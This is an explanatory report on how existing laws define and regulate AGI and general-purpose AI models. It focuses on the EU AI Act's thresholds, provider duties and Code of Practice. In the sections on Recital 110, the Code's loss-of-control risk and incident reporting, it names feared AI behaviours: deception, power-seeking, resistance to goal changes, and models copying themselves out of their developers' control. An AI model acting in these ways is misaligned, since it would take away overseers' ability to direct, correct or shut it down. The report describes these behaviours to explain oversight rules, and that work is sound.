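# Regulation of Artificial General Intelligence: What Existing Laws and Official Reports Cover

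## What does artificial general intelligence mean, and which terms do laws use?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers coined the term and AI companies popularized it, but it has no agreed legal definition, and few laws in force contain it. Legislators have mostly used other criteria to regulate the most capable AI, such as the breadth of a model's uses, the amount of computation used to train it, or the size of the company that built it. The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all take this approach. Readers who want to find out what the law requires of AGI therefore need to know the terms legislators use as well as those researchers and companies use.

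### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any kind of operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its explainer *AGI* that the term now usually means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This definition does not specify which people, which tasks, or how to test whether a system meets it.

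OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. This definition is attractive because work has a price, which can be measured.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) raised two objections to OpenAI's definition. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value. Second, a system realises economic value only once someone deploys it, and legal or social obstacles may prevent deployment even where the system could do the job. The second objection matters a good deal for regulation. If a statute adopted OpenAI's definition and courts took it to require actual use in the economy, a licensing rule that kept AI out of medicine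 would also delay the point at which a system legally counted as AGI.

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence instead of a single threshold. They separate generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

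| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can also rank high on the same scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, which is a Virtuoso at Go but at nothing else. Morris and colleagues thought that most earlier ideas of AGI fit level 2, while OpenAI's definition fits level 4 better.

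Other definitions are based on the ability to learn. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, covers AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, regardless of what it can do when first switched on. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

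Another way to define AGI draws on psychologists' tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, with 100% signifying AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The score is out of date, but this unevenness explains much of the disagreement about AGI, since a model can far surpass most people in one ability and completely lack another.

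### Why people disagree on whether AGI is here

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Asked about these remarks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he expected people would soon find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Others think it came years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming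 "AGI" is imminent*.

These people are looking at much the same evidence. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it.

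Agüera y Arcas and Walsh disagree mostly because they use different criteria for AGI. Agüera y Arcas counts only generality. Walsh requires a system to match every human cognitive ability, so one elementary failure is enough to refute the claim that it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies six families of definition, and only the one based on task performance supports the claim. Three do not support it, the economic family is inconclusive without evidence of AI replacing workers, and the sixth does not allow a yes-or-no answer.

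He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, while GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the same generation of the test. But newer results somewhat support his argument that better results will not settle the matter. Astra, in its best configuration, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world lacks.

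AGI is a difficult term for legislators to use because a legal duty needs a trigger that an official can apply to a particular model. Whoever writes the definition could also bring regulation forward or put it off, as Aguilera Briones observes. Private contracts have had the same problem. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached consequences to the arrival of AGI, but Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman now says the term has no contractual trigger and calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AI system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. It recommends that policy ignore the label and depend on specific dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

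### The terms that laws use

The EU uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for, roughly, a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The US state laws define a *foundation model* as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. They define a *frontier model* as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Elsewhere, people use "frontier" loosely for the most capable current models.

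None of these terms requires human-level ability. A chatbot that nobody would call AGI can count as a general-purpose model or a foundation model, and also as a frontier model if it has had enough training.

*Superintelligence* means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. The term appears mainly in bills and reports, and definitions differ. METR describes superintelligence as more capable than 100% of skilled humans at intellectual tasks, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires a system that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. The second standard is much higher, because a system could outperform every individual scientist and still fall short of what thousands of them achieve together.

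### Models and systems

A *model* is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers. A *system* is what a developer builds around the model: the standing instructions, memory, search tools, software that lets it act, and the interface people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. Different companies may be responsible for the model and the system, so *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) treats model developers and the businesses that deploy applications as separate targets for legislation. The EU's AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems.

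The software around a model can greatly change its test scores. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it selected, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, and the best score was 99.9%. At the low reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the other.

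Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test whole systems, because developers often do not disclose how the systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this is somewhat awkward, like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Many laws, however, tie their duties to the model, and Astra's training compute was the same in both of ARC Prize's setups.

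### Training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For the language models now in use, a rule of thumb gives a fair approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. The formula uses 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the *active* parameters, those used to process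 a given token.

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter class, but it is below the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. The same model could therefore face the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models and not count as a frontier model in California. To cross the state threshold with the same number of active parameters, its developer would have to train it on about 33 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run, and developers now use a good deal of computation for further training, which they have to add separately.

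### Five ways to pick out advanced AI

Compute is one of five devices that lawmakers can use to decide whom and what a law covers:

- They can describe generality in words, as the EU did, and leave it to regulators and courts to decide which models fit.
- They can set a compute threshold, so that the law covers any model whose training took more than a fixed number of operations.
- They can go by company size, as the state laws do when they place extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
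- They can rely on tested capability, so that duties begin once an evaluation finds that a model can, for instance, give expert help with a biological weapon.
- They can name the outcome they fear, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from one incident, and require developers to guard against it.

Most laws combine several of these criteria. The state frontier laws, for example, define models by compute, single out the largest developers by revenue, and specify the feared outcomes those developers must assess.

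### Which official texts are binding

How much any of these definitions matters depends on the kind of document that contains it. From the strongest legal force to the weakest, the order is roughly this:

1. A statute binds companies and individuals, and courts can enforce it. An EU regulation such as the AI Act belongs here, since it applies directly in every member state. Enactment and force can be years apart, though: Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado enacted an AI law in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026.
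2. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It cannot override a statute, it generally reaches companies only through what the agencies then do, and a later president can revoke it.
3. A regulator's guideline explains how an authority reads the law and plans to apply it. Courts may read the law differently.
4. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign. It can still carry weight, because under the AI Act a developer may rely on an approved code to show that it complies.
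5. A bill has no force until a legislature passes it, and most never get that far. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, enacted almost 150.
6. A report is advice, whoever commissioned it.

Ministers' statements to parliament have the same status as official reports. When a member of the UK Parliament asked what the government was doing about safety mechanisms for AGI, the minister acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and said that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The written answer gives some indication of the government's thinking but places no duty on developers.

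## Which general-purpose AI models does the EU AI Act cover, and what must their providers do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Chapter V places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A *provider* is the company or other body that develops or commissions a model and supplies it in the EU under its own name. It can have its headquarters anywhere in the world, and it still counts as a provider if it supplies the model for free.

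The chapter sets two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish some information about its training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose models *with systemic risk*, must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

### How general-purpose models came into the bill

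The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The bill sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict requirements on those it considered high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models were not in that first draft, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

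Such a scheme is hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose. One language model can write advertisements, mark essays and rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these its customers plan to use it for. If the law regulated only the final use, a small firm selling a recruitment tool would be responsible for a model that it did not train and cannot inspect.

Legislators seem to have noticed this problem before ChatGPT was launched, although ChatGPT is often said to have alerted them to it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the bill on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, and that text already contained provisions on general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only six days earlier, which was too little time to draft the provisions in response. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in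 *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023.

ChatGPT probably did more to shape the rules' form. The European Parliament's June 2023 position added duties for "foundation models", and the December 2023 compromise settled on two tiers of rules for general-purpose *models*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

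### The definition in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, which the Commission publishes online, sets several conditions for an AI model to count as general-purpose.

The sentence starts with "an AI model", a term the Act doesn't define by itself, although it does define an AI *system*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and count anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as further development of the same model.

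The next phrase in the definition describes training with "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the examples. The words "including where" introduce this phrase, so it describes a typical case, and a model trained in another way can also qualify.

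The central requirement is that the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify how many tasks and, unlike Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, does not define "competently" by a percentile. Legislators evidently meant the requirement to be easy to meet, because Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough, and the leading models passed that size years ago.

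Providers also cannot avoid the definition through their choice of business model. A model can qualify "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It must be one that "can be integrated" into a variety of other products, but it need not actually have been integrated into them. A company that uses its model only in its own chatbot is therefore still covered.

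The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. *Recital 97* limits this exception to models used solely for such work, and a developer must comply once it places the model on the market. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission also counts some internal uses if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly.

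### The Commission's numerical test

A developer cannot measure "significant generality" directly, so the Commission's guidelines offer a test that is easier to apply. A model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10^23 operations.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or else generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula given earlier. Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities.

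The test is only indicative, and the Commission applies it alongside the words of the definition. Its own examples show how the two interact:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the numerical test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that can do few tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
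| Model that only generates music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |

A model that fails the numerical test can still be general-purpose if it is general and competent, though the Commission gives no example of one. A provider can fairly easily see how to argue that a narrow model falls outside the definition, but will find it harder to tell when a small or non-linguistic model falls within it.

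The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 operations, as Pinsent Masons reported at the time. It raised the figure after deciding that several models it had used to set the threshold were unrepresentative, since universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The final figure matches the "billion parameters" of Recital 98 only roughly. Among the models in the guidelines' annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

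Developers who do not want to count parameters and tokens can work from their hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The annex applies this calculation to an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed, training takes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which is quite a wide margin for a model so close to the 10^23 threshold.

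### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies further train existing models for their own purposes. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The Commission considers it a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

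Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. Often the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, so the guidelines replace it with the legal threshold for the model's tier. For a systemic-risk model, that threshold is 10^25, which lowers the limit to about 3.3 × 10^24. A company whose modification falls between these two limits could therefore become a provider only because the original developer keeps its figures secret.

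A company that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model needs to cover only the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the company must also meet the additional duties for such models and notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. Compute is also a rather poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. A company can remove a model's safeguards with very little training, which would leave it far below the threshold. The Commission could still apply its underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, and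 most will presumably plan on that basis.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. Even a serious danger is therefore arguably not systemic in this sense if much weaker models pose it equally.

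It is difficult to check whether a model matches "the most advanced models", so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations. This is a hundred times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the 10^25 threshold.

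*Cumulative* compute includes fine-tuning and, under the guidelines, the compute that providers spend generating artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count safety testing or failed experiments. If it *distils* a larger model by training a smaller one to imitate it, it does not have to count the larger model's training either, so the smaller model may come close to the larger one's abilities and still fall below 10^25.

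From there the procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will need. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training has begun. If it is below, the provider keeps watching the total, since later training could push the model over.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission expects evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results.
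3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. In the meantime the provider owes all the upper tier's duties. If the Commission accepts, those duties stop when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission will not accept an argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This seems right, since safeguards can fail, and a provider could otherwise avoid supervision by promising the safeguards that supervision is meant to check.

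The more promising argument for a provider is that its model is no longer near the frontier. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the best models at the time, and the Commission expects the required level to rise. But the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations, so a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations exceeds it even if the leading models used fifty times as much. In assessing the arguments, the Commission considers the model's benchmark scores and how far it exceeds the threshold.

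### Designation and changes to the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier itself, even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 operations. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission must determine, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

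SpringLex's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used for training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do, including how many tasks it can perform without further training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use. The sixth is the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end-users.

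The fifth criterion is close to the definitions of AGI that are based on the ability to learn. It gives officials a legal basis for regulating a model because it can learn almost any new skill. But the ability to learn is one of several considerations, and the annex gives no weights or passing scores.

A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation and must give new and objective reasons. If the request is refused, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

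The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks to it, through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. Either the Parliament or the Council can block such an act. The Act requires the Commission to use this power when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold outdated. Raising the threshold would exclude older models, while lowering it would include models that achieve more with less training.

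### What providers must do

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints the duties in Articles 53 and 55 from the consolidated text. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main tasks:

- It keeps technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hands this to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission lists the model's architecture, its data and its energy consumption among the contents.
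- It gives businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect the reservations by which copyright owners opt out of having their works mined for data.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

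Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. These duties mostly help other people use the model responsibly or enforce their rights, and none of them requires the provider to show that its model is safe.

Article 55 adds safety requirements for systemic-risk models only. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

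The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems as one that leads to a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission applies this definition to models as well and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. This would include a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

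Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with both articles. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Relief for open-source models

Providers of open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from some of these duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
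|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning is that a provider has less to disclose when anyone can examine its model. But an open model reveals little about its training data, so the two duties on copyright and training content still apply.

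To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission does not accept licences that allow only non-commercial use or require extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider also cannot make money from access to the model, for instance by offering it solely on a website that carries paid advertising. The provider may still charge for optional support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

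### Military and research exclusions

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that any person or organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry must therefore still meet the duties in Chapter V. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a general-purpose model that a developer builds only for a defence ministry.

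The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) explains. This exclusion depends on the model's purpose, so it can last indefinitely. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so this exclusion ends when the provider releases the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads Article 2(8) together with the exception in Article 3(63).

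Article 2(8) is hard to reconcile with the obligations for systemic-risk models. The Commission expects providers of these models to notify it before training starts and to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. Recital 97 also states that these models "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations. A recital cannot override an article, so a provider that planned never to sell its model could argue that Article 2(8) exempts it, but relying on that argument would be risky.

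### Recital 110 on control, alignment and self-replication

The Act comes closest to the usual concerns about AGI in Recital 110. The recitals of an EU law give the legislators' reasons for it. They impose no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

Recital 110 lists dangers already raised in international discussions. One is unintended problems of control relating to *alignment* with human intent, meaning whether a model pursues the goals people want it to. Another is that models might copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. According to the recital, risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and the model's autonomy and access to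 tools also affect it.

Article 55 gives these dangers legal force, because a provider that must assess and mitigate systemic risks can hardly leave out the ones that the legislators named. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) likewise includes loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

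The Act does not prohibit building a model that can replicate itself or train its successors, and a provider does not need a licence before it starts building. The Act also does not state how well aligned a model must be or how much risk may remain after mitigation.

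## How are the EU rules for general-purpose models carried out and enforced?

The AI Act leaves much of the practical detail open. Article 55, for instance, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not set out how. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that supplies this detail. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand information, test models and act against providers that break the rules. By 6 December it had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the Commission had not publicly opened a formal case, ordered a model off the market or fined anyone.

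### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters:

- The Transparency chapter includes a form on which providers can record the technical information that the Act requires.
- The Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the Act's demand for a copyright policy.
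- The Safety and Security chapter describes how to manage systemic risks, so it concerns only providers in the Act's upper tier.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The duties come from the Act, so a company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet all of them.

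Signing the Code mainly affects how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission has committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission also gave signatories an informal one-year grace period to adapt, during which the AI Office would not accuse them of breaking the Code or the Act (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

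The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. The Code goes into much more detail than the Act, but Meta remains free to comply in some other way, though it is less clear how much freedom that gives it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, infers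 from the AI Office's questions that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be following its three chapters by another route. If that reading is right, the Code is becoming a benchmark for all providers, including those that haven't signed it.

### The Safety and Security chapter step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text, which contains ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a framework that explains how it will assess and limit the risks from its models. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and no more than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk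 than any it has built so far.

Each model then goes through a full assessment before release:

1. The developer identifies the risks. It goes through the kinds of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, works out which risks are systemic for this model, and writes scenarios of how each could come about.
2. It analyses each risk. This involves gathering outside evidence, testing the model, tracing the paths by which it could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".
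3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it has set out in its framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office a *Model Report* that justifies its decision.

Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

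Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever other risks it finds in the first step. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of control.

The chapter defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists ways this might happen, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking, a model's resistance to changes in its goals, and a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own. The definition does not require a model to have human-level intelligence or to have caused any damage. An appendix lists capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. Two of them, the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks" and the ability to automate AI research, come close to common ideas of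 AGI.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable *tiers* based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities.

A developer might set three tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the lowest tier can help a beginner exploit known flaws, one in the middle can find new flaws, and one in the highest can break into a well-defended network without help. If tests place a new model in the middle tier, the developer applies the safeguards its framework lists for that tier. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities or users may get around the safeguards.

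The developer draws these lines itself and has to justify them. The chapter does not set a maximum probability of disaster, which is understandable because nobody can reliably calculate the probability that a model will escape control. As a result, two signatories could reach different conclusions about similar models, and the AI Office will often have to judge the quality of a company's reasoning.

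The Model Report that a developer gives the Office must state the conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Developers generally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

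However, the company only has to provide the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to provide the full report. The chapter does not require the Office to approve a release.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the equivalent version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. Evaluators can use this access to find out what the model can do when its safeguards are reduced.

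### Incidents and security

Signatories also agree to deadlines for reporting serious incidents that their models cause directly or indirectly:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
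| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time allowed for reporting begins when the company learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

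A signatory must protect its models against at least two kinds of attacker. The first is an outside group without state backing, roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The second is insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models trying to copy themselves. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

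### Powers since August 2026

The AI Office could only work with providers informally during the first year of the rules. It can now use formal powers, which Christoph sets out in order of severity:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or after the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
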